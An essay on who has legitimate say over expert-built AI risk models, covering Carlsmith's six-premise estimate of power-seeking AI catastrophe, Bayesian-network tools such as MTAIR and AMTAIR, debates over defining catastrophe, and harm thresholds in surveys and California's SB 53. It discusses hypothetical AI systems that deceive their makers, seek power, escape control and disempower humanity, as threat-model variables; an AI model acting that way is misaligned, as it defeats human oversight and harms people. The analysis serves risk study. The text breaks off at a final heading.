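# The democratic legitimacy of expert-built AI risk models

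## What an AI risk graph is and why its authors hold power

An AI risk model is a structured account of how artificial intelligence could lead to some harm, usually with estimates of how likely and how large the harm is. Many are risk graphs, diagrams in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. Researchers build them to turn a vague worry about AI into separate claims that others can inspect and dispute one at a time.

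Few people build such models, but the harms in them would affect nearly everyone. That imbalance matters more as governments come to rely on expert accounts of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, stems from a mandate world leaders gave at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and aims to supply evidence for "critical decisions" about general-purpose AI. It reviews evidence and contains no risk graph, but it shows how specialists' judgements about AI reach policymakers.

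### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Joseph Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is a good one for learning the parts. The harm is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Human extinction would count, and a permanent loss of control over the future might too.

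Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, meaning AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they represent reasonably accurately how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Six premises, each about what will happen by 2070, lead from the first such system to catastrophe.

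| Premise | Estimate, if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
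| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each row is a variable that can be true or false. The graph of the argument has an arrow from every premise to each later one, because the answer to an earlier question changes what one should think about later ones. The last row is the outcome variable, the harm whose probability the graph is meant to estimate.

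The middle column holds conditional probabilities, which readers can easily mistake for overall ones. The 40% beside premise 5 is the chance that AI disempowers humanity given that APS systems already exist, people have strong reasons to deploy them, safe versions are much harder to build, and some deployed systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying all six probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen to more than 10%.

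Carlsmith gives a reason for every figure. His 65% for premise 4, for example, allows for the possibility that earlier, smaller accidents might frighten people into acting, and for companies' strong motives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He gives premise 5 a probability of 40% because damage on the scale of about six Hurricane Katrinas is still far from the end of human control. These figures are considered judgements, since there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate frequencies.

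Because the six numbers are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. When Carlsmith put low-end and then high-end values into all six, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and which considerations seemed salient that day. Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and offers them mainly so that people can disagree more productively. Carlsmith also presents them as personal views, not Open Philanthropy's, in the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. People who quote the 5% estimate can easily leave out these caveats.

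### From a chain of premises to a Bayesian network

The standard mathematical form for a graph of this kind is the Bayesian network. It has two ingredients. One is a set of variables joined by arrows without loops, so that nobody who follows the arrows can return to the starting point. The other is a table for each variable, which gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph). Together they fix the probability of every possible state of the world that the model can describe:

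P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Carlsmith's multiplication is this formula applied to a single path, the one on which every premise is true. A complete network of six yes-or-no variables, each depending on all the earlier ones, would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities. Carlsmith needed only six because the calculation treats every other path as adding nothing to the total. Carlsmith acknowledges that a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. The 5% is therefore a lower bound for that kind of catastrophe, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to account for the other paths. The calculation excludes other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.

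Once the tables are full, software can produce a single number and also infer the likely causes of an observed effect. It can fix a variable at a chosen value, as a policy might, and recompute everything downstream. It can also run a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs or the structure to show how much the results change. These functions make the format attractive to people who advise governments.

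### How MTAIR and AMTAIR turn prose into diagrams

Two projects have tried to do this for the wider debate about AI risk. The older is Modeling Transformative AI Risks, or MTAIR. It grew out of a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that laid out the main "cruxes", the points that disagreements about advanced AI depend on. David Manheim introduced the project in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (July 2021), a series of online posts. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), is much broader than Carlsmith's six premises. Its model starts with analogies and general prior beliefs about AI, then covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of progress after that, whether safety research could help, and finally several ways humans might lose control.

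The younger project, AMTAIR, set out to automate this work. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Valentin Meyer (2025) built a system that uses language models (AI programs trained on large amounts of text) to extract Bayesian networks from written arguments. Meyer's background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, describes how the MTAIR team had worked by hand. They broke an argument into claims, collected probabilities from interviews and the literature, tested which inputs mattered most, and published an interactive diagram in the program Analytica. Their version of Carlsmith's argument has three regions: the chain of premises, "outside views" such as the record of earlier transformative technologies, and the weights that combine the two. Someone has to choose these weights. In a simple weighted average, a 5% estimate from the premises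 and a 1% estimate from the outside views give 3% if they count equally and 4% if the premises count three times as much.

Meyer estimates that one such model takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time. Using it required the Analytica software and some technical skill, and the experts whose arguments the MTAIR team had mapped often could not use it without help. The team wanted criticism, but in its posts it sought this from "the community" as a form of expert elicitation, a way of turning experts' judgements into inputs for the model. The first outsiders able to correct the model were therefore people who already read AI safety forums.

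AMTAIR is much faster. Its design chapter, *AMTAIR*, splits the extraction into two steps. First, a language model picks out the causal claims in a text and arranges them in an indented outline, with causes beneath their effects. Then the program turns the outline into questions about probability, which the language model answers from the text where it can. A person can correct the structure before the second step. Ordinary code then checks the structure for loops, builds the network and draws it as an interactive web page.

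The system generated over 100 probability questions from Carlsmith's argument, whereas Carlsmith had given six numbers. For example, the decision to deploy a system that may be misaligned, meaning that its objectives differ from what its makers intended, depends on whether incentives are strong and whether the AI deceives its makers. It therefore needs four conditional probabilities, one for each combination. AMTAIR's table puts deployment at 90% with strong incentives and deception, 75% with strong incentives alone, 60% with deception alone and 30% with neither. None of these four figures appear in Carlsmith's premises. Meyer writes that the language model used Carlsmith's explicit estimates where it could and inferred "reasonable values elsewhere".

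Inferred values can affect the conclusion of a policy argument. Suppose, for illustration, that incentives are strong with a probability of 80% and that deception occurs half the time, independently. The chance of deployment in the network is then 75%, and it falls to 66% if deception is ruled out. A reader might conclude that a ban or a technical fix aimed at deception would reduce the risk by nine percentage points, and might credit the finding to Carlsmith, although it depends on four numbers that a language model produced.

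Risk graphs can also contain errors. The published extract puts the probability of human disempowerment at 0.208 and the chance that disempowerment leads to catastrophe at 95%. That makes catastrophe about 20% likely, yet the same extract lists it at 5%. Multiplying Carlsmith's first three estimates gives 0.208, while multiplying all five estimates up to disempowerment gives 0.054. This looks like a slip, and anyone who redoes the arithmetic can find it, but a reader who looks only at the coloured diagram would have no reason to check.

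Human readers disagree too. Meyer had two people map the same texts independently, and *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, reports that their graphs overlapped by roughly 85% on the main causal relationships, while their probability estimates had a correlation of only about 0.6. The software's probabilities came within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases. Two people are weak evidence for any general claim, and a tolerance of 0.15 is generous when the probability being estimated is 5%. Still, it is plausible that careful readers can agree on which causal relationships an argument describes but differ widely on the probabilities.

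### Five choices and the power that comes with them

Whoever builds a model of this kind, by hand or with software, has to settle five things.

1. The harm. Carlsmith chose existential catastrophe from AI systems that humans no longer control. A model that ended in mass unemployment or wrongful arrests would need other premises almost from the start.
2. The variables and the arrows between them. Carlsmith has six premises, and an appendix compresses the same argument into three.
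3. The people who supply the estimates. Carlsmith supplied all six, the MTAIR team went to experts and published work, and AMTAIR adds the guesses of a language model.
4. The acceptable level of risk. Carlsmith sets no risk threshold, a level at which some action such as a pause would be required, but does call the risk "disturbingly substantive", which is already a view about how much is too much.
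5. The form of publication. A long report, a file that opens only in specialist software and a web page with adjustable numbers will reach different people and let them do different things.

Modellers cannot settle any of these choices by arithmetic. Two competent modellers could start from the same evidence and make every choice differently without either making a mistake.

Whether the choices amount to power depends on how the model is used. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, describe power as the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect other people's interests. By that standard, Carlsmith's report alone gave its author very little power, because it bound nobody and readers were free to put in their own numbers. A model gives its author more power when an institution adopts it and acts on its output. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example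 of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American judges consult when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. In their view, this use of the tool in effect moved some of the state's power to Northpointe, the company behind it.

A risk graph could acquire the same sort of influence over AI policy. Meyer suggests that standards bodies use AMTAIR to compare limits on computing power, that regulators use it to test liability rules, and that diplomats build shared models as a basis for treaties. These uses are still proposals. If any were adopted, the modeller's five choices would shape a rule that applied to everyone. COMPAS scores one defendant at a time, and that defendant at least knows their own liberty is at stake. A risk graph's affected public is the people who did not build the model but would suffer the harm or bear the burden of preventing it. That could include most of the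 world's population, and few of them would know the model existed.

### What democratic legitimacy means for a model

Democratic legitimacy is the rightful standing of a decision among the people bound by it. A decision earns that standing because those people had a fair say in it, or because it can be justified to them. For a risk model it comes down to three questions:

- Who had a say? If a model informs a rule on when companies must stop training an AI system, did anyone besides its authors help to choose the harm, the estimates or the threshold?
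- Was the process fair and open? Outsiders need to be able to see the choices, challenge them and get an answer.
- Do the results serve the people affected, or mainly those who commissioned the model?

The division follows one that Stone and Mittelstadt take from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who distinguishes who holds power, how they use it and for what ends. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves use "legitimacy" more narrowly. They argue that it can rest only on who holds power, and that good conduct or good results do not entitle anybody to power over others. This is a strong reason not to treat a transparent and well-meant model as though it had public authority. The broader sense is still more practical for risk models, because people object to them on all three counts and each objection needs a different remedy. Publishing a model's assumptions, for instance, does not give the people left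 out of choosing them a say.

Legitimacy is also different from accuracy. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who is bad with money. Even if you are an excellent investor and care only about the friend's welfare, you have no right to run the friend's finances. Similarly, knowing that the risk of AI catastrophe was exactly 5% would not settle whether that risk is worth running for faster medical research, or who should decide. Philosophers disagree about how far experts may settle such questions for other people. Conversely, a citizens' assembly chosen with perfect fairness could endorse a model that forecasts badly.

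Legitimacy also differs from public acceptance. Social scientists, following Max Weber, often call an institution legitimate when people believe that it is. These beliefs can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. They add that automated systems give an illusion of objectivity, which makes misplaced trust more likely. A risk graph full of decimals may well have a similar effect. A survey that found wide trust in such a graph would be little evidence of its legitimacy if the respondents had never heard of the choices built into it. Acceptance has practical value, since a policy that the public rejects will not last long, but it cannot replace giving people a fair say.

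The exclusion objection holds that risk graphs fail this test. Meyer sets it out in a chapter called *Discussion*. According to the objection, when a policy debate takes the form of graphs and equations, people without technical training are excluded and those comfortable with formal models gain influence. A small group of specialists would then make decisions that bear on the future of humanity, at the expense of democratic participation. Meyer replies that a well-designed interface can open expert reasoning to outsiders.

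## Deciding what counts as the catastrophe

An interface of the kind Meyer proposes lets outsiders change the numbers in a risk graph, but someone has already chosen the harm at the end of it. That choice determines which other harms can affect the result. In a Bayesian network, changing a variable changes the probability of the outcome only if a path of arrows leads from that variable to the outcome. If the outcome is human extinction, a rule that saves a million households from AI-assisted fraud scores zero unless the modeller has drawn a path from fraud to extinction.

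Carlsmith's headline figure of 5% covers only existential catastrophe, so it excludes disasters that people manage to contain. In his estimates, the trillion-dollar damage in premise 4 has a cumulative probability of 13.5%, and a 60% chance of then stopping short of human disempowerment. A contained disaster of that size therefore has a probability of 13.5% × 60%, or about 8%, which makes it more likely than the existential catastrophe.

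### Bostrom's definitions

Carlsmith defines the catastrophe as a drastic loss of value in the futures open to humanity, one of a group of related definitions that began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) trace these definitions and object to them. Both critics worked inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

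In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The 2013 version mentions premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of that life's "potential for desirable future development". Bostrom listed four ways this could come about:

1. Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.
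2. Humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stops advancing.
3. Humanity gets there, but in an irredeemably flawed way.
4. Humanity gets there, and ruin follows before it can fulfil its potential.

Extinction is only part of this list. Cremer and Kemp point out that a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years, but without major technological progress, falls under the second heading. It therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, just as a nuclear war that killed everyone would.

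Two modellers who agree on every fact about AI could still give a government opposite advice if they define the catastrophe differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent halt to AI development would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 1% but create a 10% chance that technology stagnates forever. The halt removes four-fifths of the risk if the outcome variable is extinction, but raises the risk from 5% to 11% if it is existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, which includes permanent stagnation.

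Later definitions sound more neutral. The philosopher Toby Ord writes of risks that threaten "humanity's longterm potential", and he and Owen Cotton-Barratt write of events that cause the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Neither definition specifies what the potential or the value consists of. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then decide this in a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They add that Bostrom's definition is at least open about its values, so readers can reject them.

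Carlsmith's last premise, a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, also involves a value judgment, though it looks like a forecast. The premise assumes that humanity has already lost control, so the probability depends largely on how bad one considers that loss. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about what AI systems will do but put this probability at 50% would get a total of 2.7% instead of 5.1%.

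### The three beliefs underneath

Cremer and Kemp argue that these definitions make sense only against a background of three beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, for instance as enhanced humans or digital minds with longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, no matter who enjoys it or when. Adding happy people to the universe makes it better.
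- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

Under transhumanism, a halt to technology counts as a loss. Total utilitarianism makes the loss enormous because it counts everyone who would otherwise have existed, and strong longtermism lets that loss outweigh the needs of people alive now. Cremer and Kemp discuss a calculation by Bostrom that starts from a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10⁵⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives, which would outweigh any benefit to the roughly eight billion people alive today.

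Cremer and Kemp call the combination the "techno-utopian approach". The label is hardly neutral, and they accept that it describes an ideal type and that individual writers may hold some of the beliefs and reject others. Ord, for example, offers reasons for caring about extinction that rest on duties between generations and on the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp reply that these are good reasons to fear extinction but do not show that most of what matters lies in the distant future.

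The claim about how many people hold the three beliefs is stated more confidently than the evidence warrants. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be a smaller group. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men, with a median age in the early thirties. This gives an idea of who joins the association but not of how many other people would agree with it, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows. They also cite surveys by Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and others, in which the public's views on future people and extinction depended heavily on context or wording.

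The better argument is that the three beliefs together can't have more supporters than the least popular of them. Cremer and Kemp's conclusion that the combination is "likely a rare view" is therefore reasonable, even without a poll that asks about it directly.

### Why they call it undemocratic

A rare belief doesn't threaten democracy if it stays within academic discussion, so Cremer and Kemp's charge also depends on the claims that the subject concerns everyone and that the people who hold the belief have influence. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an "elite" as a group with decision-making power whose members a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They argue that researchers on existential risk fit this definition because most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires supply much of their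 money.

Cremer and Kemp give examples of the field's influence to answer the objection that scholars write papers and do not make decisions. A report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk, Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work while British prime minister, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, passed the field's advice to the UK government. These examples show that scholars have access to people in power, but not that they control decisions.

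Cremer and Kemp also think the values behind a definition of catastrophe affect the advice. Ord's book *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk this century, yet it recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this reflects either a belief that nobody can stop technology or a wish to have it. They do not prove the motive, and a person could favour safety research because a ban looks unworkable. Still, their example shows why the definition matters, since transhumanists see slower progress as a danger, while other people may see faster progress as one.

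Their case for democracy has three parts. First, the future of humanity is a shared project, so anyone who leaves people out owes them a compelling reason. Second, they cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, as well as Landemore, to argue that groups whose members think in different ways make fewer mistakes. Third, ordinary voters would block extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. The second argument is the weakest of the three when applied to the choice of outcome variable. People who disagree about which futures are bad are not all looking for the same answer, so it is hard to say what a mistake would be.

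Cremer and Kemp's (2024) book chapter version, in *Democratising Risk*, keeps nearly all of this, including the old survey figures. It sharpens the political charge in an opening summary, which states that the approach suits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to existential risk. It also gives more prominence to a practical suggestion from a 2021 footnote, to begin by listing dystopias that should be avoided according to most moral theories. Such a list would be easier to agree on than humanity's potential, and a modeller could use it directly.

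### Replies, and what survives them

Nearly every moral view treats human extinction as very bad, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. They cite three philosophers who reach that conclusion, or something close to it, without counting the billions of people who would never be born. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points to the suffering and psychological trauma that extinction could cause, Johann Frick to the value of humanity in itself, and James Lenman to the harm done to the generations that live through it. A modeller can therefore choose extinction as the outcome without being a transhumanist, a utilitarian or a longtermist.

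Another reply is that fields specialise. Cancer researchers presumably care more about cancer than the average citizen does, and few people would call that undemocratic. Those who care most about the far future will gather in the one small field devoted to it, while people with other values dominate nearly every other field, and each group gets more say over what it cares about most. This works well as long as the field's conclusions bind only the field, but badly once they lead to policies that burden everyone, such as worldwide surveillance or a ban on a technology. Defenders can answer that democratic lawmaking brings in many other interests before such policies are adopted. That answer is fair for a bill that legislators debate in public, but weaker when officials accept a model's probability as a technical input without examining the definition behind it.

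Defenders can also reply that a politics that neglects long-term risks itself excludes people who are not yet born, who cannot vote and may be the largest group of all. How persuasive this is depends on whether someone already believes that possible future people have claims on us, which is the point in dispute.

A view isn't wrong just because few people hold it. Early opponents of slavery were often outnumbered. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and base their case on the danger of relying on a single unusual view when nobody is certain which moral theory is correct. Their objection is therefore about who should choose the outcome, and it would stand even if total utilitarianism were true.

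Most of the argument about the three beliefs does not apply to a model that counts only deaths or extinction. Such a model is close to what Cremer and Kemp recommend. They want researchers to study the probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. Separating them would also reduce confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, but Ord's category is much broader.

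Three problems remain even for the narrower model. The first is that its probability can't guide a decision until someone decides how much weight to give the outcome. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If only people alive today count, that is worth about 8 million expected lives. If future people also count, it is worth 10 trillion, using the low estimate of 10¹⁶ lives that Cremer and Kemp quote for a humanity that never leaves Earth. The narrower model removes the longtermist premise from the graph, but anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis still has to decide whether to accept it.

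A model that counts only deaths also leaves out any harm from prevention that doesn't kill people. Bostrom has discussed protecting the world from dangerous inventions by constantly monitoring everyone through wearable cameras and microphones. The model would count this surveillance as an improvement if it prevented one death and caused none. Cremer and Kemp call the dangers of preventive measures "response risks" and argue that researchers in this field mostly ignore them.

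Finally, the narrower outcome gains agreement by excluding other outcomes, including some that almost everyone would want to avoid. A permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, need not kill anyone, so an extinction model leaves it out. This is the strongest reason for keeping a broader definition like Carlsmith's, and it does not depend on any view about colonising space. It also means that modellers have no neutral outcome to choose.

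### What a death is worth on two harm scales

Many models set a threshold lower than extinction and define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or a financial loss. These definitions contain value judgements, even though they look more objective. Dividing the financial loss by the number of deaths gives the amount of money that the definition treats as equivalent to one death.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause harm at each of five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. If these thresholds are equally bad, one death is as bad as a $100,000 loss.

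California sets a very different threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or that cause property damage or losses above $1 billion. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives $20 million a person, 200 times the figure from the expert survey.

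Including serious injury widens the gap further, because on the Californian scale even a badly injured survivor corresponds to $20 million. Readers can easily miss that injuries count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, gives the full definition, but its opening synopsis shortens the test to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

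The implied figures vary even within a single scale or bill. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft that set the threshold at 100 people and the same $1 billion.

| Where the level begins | People | Money | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, "substantial" | 1 casualty | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expert survey, "severe" | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
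| Expert survey, "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53, earlier draft | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |

It would be unfair to conclude that the legislators or the researchers believe these prices. SB 53 uses its two numbers as separate triggers for the same legal duties, and legislators could have picked each for its own practical reasons. Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors at a given level might not be equivalent. Their example is "authoritarian lock-in", which shares the top level with 1 million deaths but might be closer to more than 100 million. They needed a common scale to compare such different risks, and they adapted published ones.

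The pilot version of the survey set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion. The team raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and because other work on global catastrophes tends to use a threshold of $100 billion or more. If the threshold for deaths stayed the same, the implied price of a death rose from $10,000 to $100,000, even though nobody had changed their mind about the value of a life. The change also left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is now above the severe range but below the catastrophic one.

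Merging the two triggers into one outcome variable creates a problem. "Catastrophe" then occurs if either threshold is met, so the probability depends mostly on whichever is easier to meet. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 per person worldwide. An expert who reports a 10% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of a loss like that, while the minister who reads the figure thinks of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at roughly 800 million deaths produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Different people made those forecasts, so the definition explains only part of the difference.

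### What totals leave out

How a law or model adds up harm can matter as much as the size of its threshold. SB 53 counts only harm from a "single incident", and only if an AI model helps to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A thousand separate incidents that killed 40 people each would leave 40,000 dead without meeting the definition. The definition also excludes wrongful arrests and lost jobs, however many there are. It excludes the lawful activity of the federal government too, so a risk model built on the statute would leave out people harmed by a lawful military use of AI. These limits may be sensible for a law about a few large companies, but they are much less sensible for a general account of what can go wrong.

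Totals also don't show who is harmed. A million deaths is the same number whether they are spread across the world or wipe out most of one small country. Totals in money also give less weight to harm to poor people, because they have less to lose. An AI system that, acting alone, stole $1.1 billion from an investment fund would cross California's threshold, but one that stole $500 from each of a million poor households would not, even if all the thefts counted as one incident, because the total would be $500 million. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. If so, a person who loses $500 out of $1,000 loses as much well-being as one who loses $5 million out of $10 million, yet the second loss adds 10,000 times as much to a money total.

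Other harms have no agreed unit. The scale used by Saeri and colleagues covers ten kinds of harm, including discrimination, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, which it describes in words. The experts had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, "systemic oppression at global scale" was the more likely route to the top level. The scale has no column for animals or AI systems. For the question on AI welfare, the team told experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. The team warns against reading the resulting low scores as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

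One response is to let the people affected help set the weights. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose a severity score with weights set this way for seven kinds of harm to democracy, from the exclusion of whole communities to the concentration of power in a few firms. They admit that some harms, such as the erosion of civic trust, may be hard to measure, that powerful groups could manipulate the weights, and that it is unclear how to identify legitimate representatives of a community. A weighted score can therefore replace a dispute over who chose the harm with one over who chose the weights.

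A modeller can avoid part of this problem by ending the graph in several outcome variables, with deaths, losses by income group and loss of political rights each reported separately. Bayesian networks allow this without any new mathematics. Nobody then has to decide inside the model how much a death counts relative to other losses. But such a model cannot be used to rank two policies when one saves more lives and the other protects more rights. Someone has to make that choice openly, which is probably how it should be made in a democracy.

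## Choosing the variables and the arrows between them

Reporting deaths, losses and political rights separately helps only if the graph also contains their causes. Leaving out a cause or its arrow amounts to assuming that the cause has no effect. Few modellers would defend that assumption if asked directly.

Two recent methods for estimating the cyber risks of AI show how modellers make these choices. One starts from a long list of possible attacks and ends in a sum of money. The other starts from a limit that AI should not cross and works back to things researchers can measure.

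### From 560 attack scenarios to a dollar figure

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a six-step method that they have tested in depth only on cyberattacks that use large language models.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of the three gave 560 combinations. The team dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyist hackers attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured attacks that have happened before. From the rest it picked a small set that covers the main ways AI could help attackers.
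2. Break each scenario into numbers: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.
3. Estimate those numbers for a world without AI, using historical records and case studies.
4. Pick benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, that bear on each number.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
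6. Combine everything in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and so produces a spread of possible annual damages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $3 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 150 groups, eight attempts and a 3% success rate, the expected damage rises to $108 million. A regulator could compare that increase with a limit set in advance.

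Murray and colleagues acknowledge that because they favour attacks with a history, they may overlook wholly new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-written worm. They think this is acceptable because they look only 12 months ahead, and new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total over that period. That is reasonable for an annual estimate, but much less so if a legislature uses the same scenarios to write a law that will last 20 years.

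Murray and colleagues also leave out the "leak" term, a standard correction that adds a small probability that the outcome happens by some route nobody has drawn. They acknowledge its importance but set it to zero to keep this early version simple. Rare, enormous losses also get too little weight, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack and not the full spread of attacks. The team recommends modelling such losses separately.

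A missing arrow can matter as much as a missing scenario. More groups would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but the team does not currently model that link. If two futures are equally likely, one with 50 attempts and a 1% success rate and the other with 150 attempts and a 3% success rate, the average number of successful attacks is 2.5. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 2, a fifth too low.

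Most of these simplifications lower the estimate, so it can show that a risk is too high but is poor evidence that a risk is low enough. The cyber models also exclude some harm because they measure it as economic damage in US dollars. A leak of a patient's psychiatric records adds to the total only if someone puts a price on it.

### From a threshold to an opened email

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, work in the opposite direction, starting with a statement of what would be intolerable. In their example, AI's effect is intolerable when it changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or when it changes the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. They admit that this wording is as vague as some of the company policies they criticise, but their method is supposed to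 make it precise.

The modellers split the statement into elements and each element into variables. They draw on data and experts to decide which variables influence which, and take the probabilities from test results, incident reports and expert judgement. When new evidence arrives, the network updates the probability of having crossed the line.

The worked example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access. The sample network has nodes for attack, such as how well AI writes, and for defence, such as how well software filters email. Giving defences their own nodes lets a user ask which one would lower the risk most. The last node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

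The sample network stops at an odd point, when an employee opens an email. Opening it may do no harm or may shut down a hospital, and the network does not distinguish between the two. The same paper also describes criminals who clone a relative's voice to demand a ransom, or use fake images in sexual blackmail. Someone who used the network to choose policies would probably buy better email filters for companies and do nothing for those victims.

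Jackson and colleagues offer the network as an illustration and expect early networks to be fairly small and to address narrow questions, so their choice of phishing shouldn't be read as a judgment about whose suffering counts. Phishing is also easier to measure. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on messages from a fully automated system, the same share as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An experiment on sexual blackmail would be very hard to justify. Still, a network built around harms with plentiful data will tend to protect the people whose harms researchers have already measured.

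A third design prioritizes coverage. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object to testing only the hazards that people commonly cite. They guide assessors through an index of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They then trace possible routes to harm in both directions. The trade-off is less precision, since assessors place each risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming".

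### What a second path does to the ranking of policies

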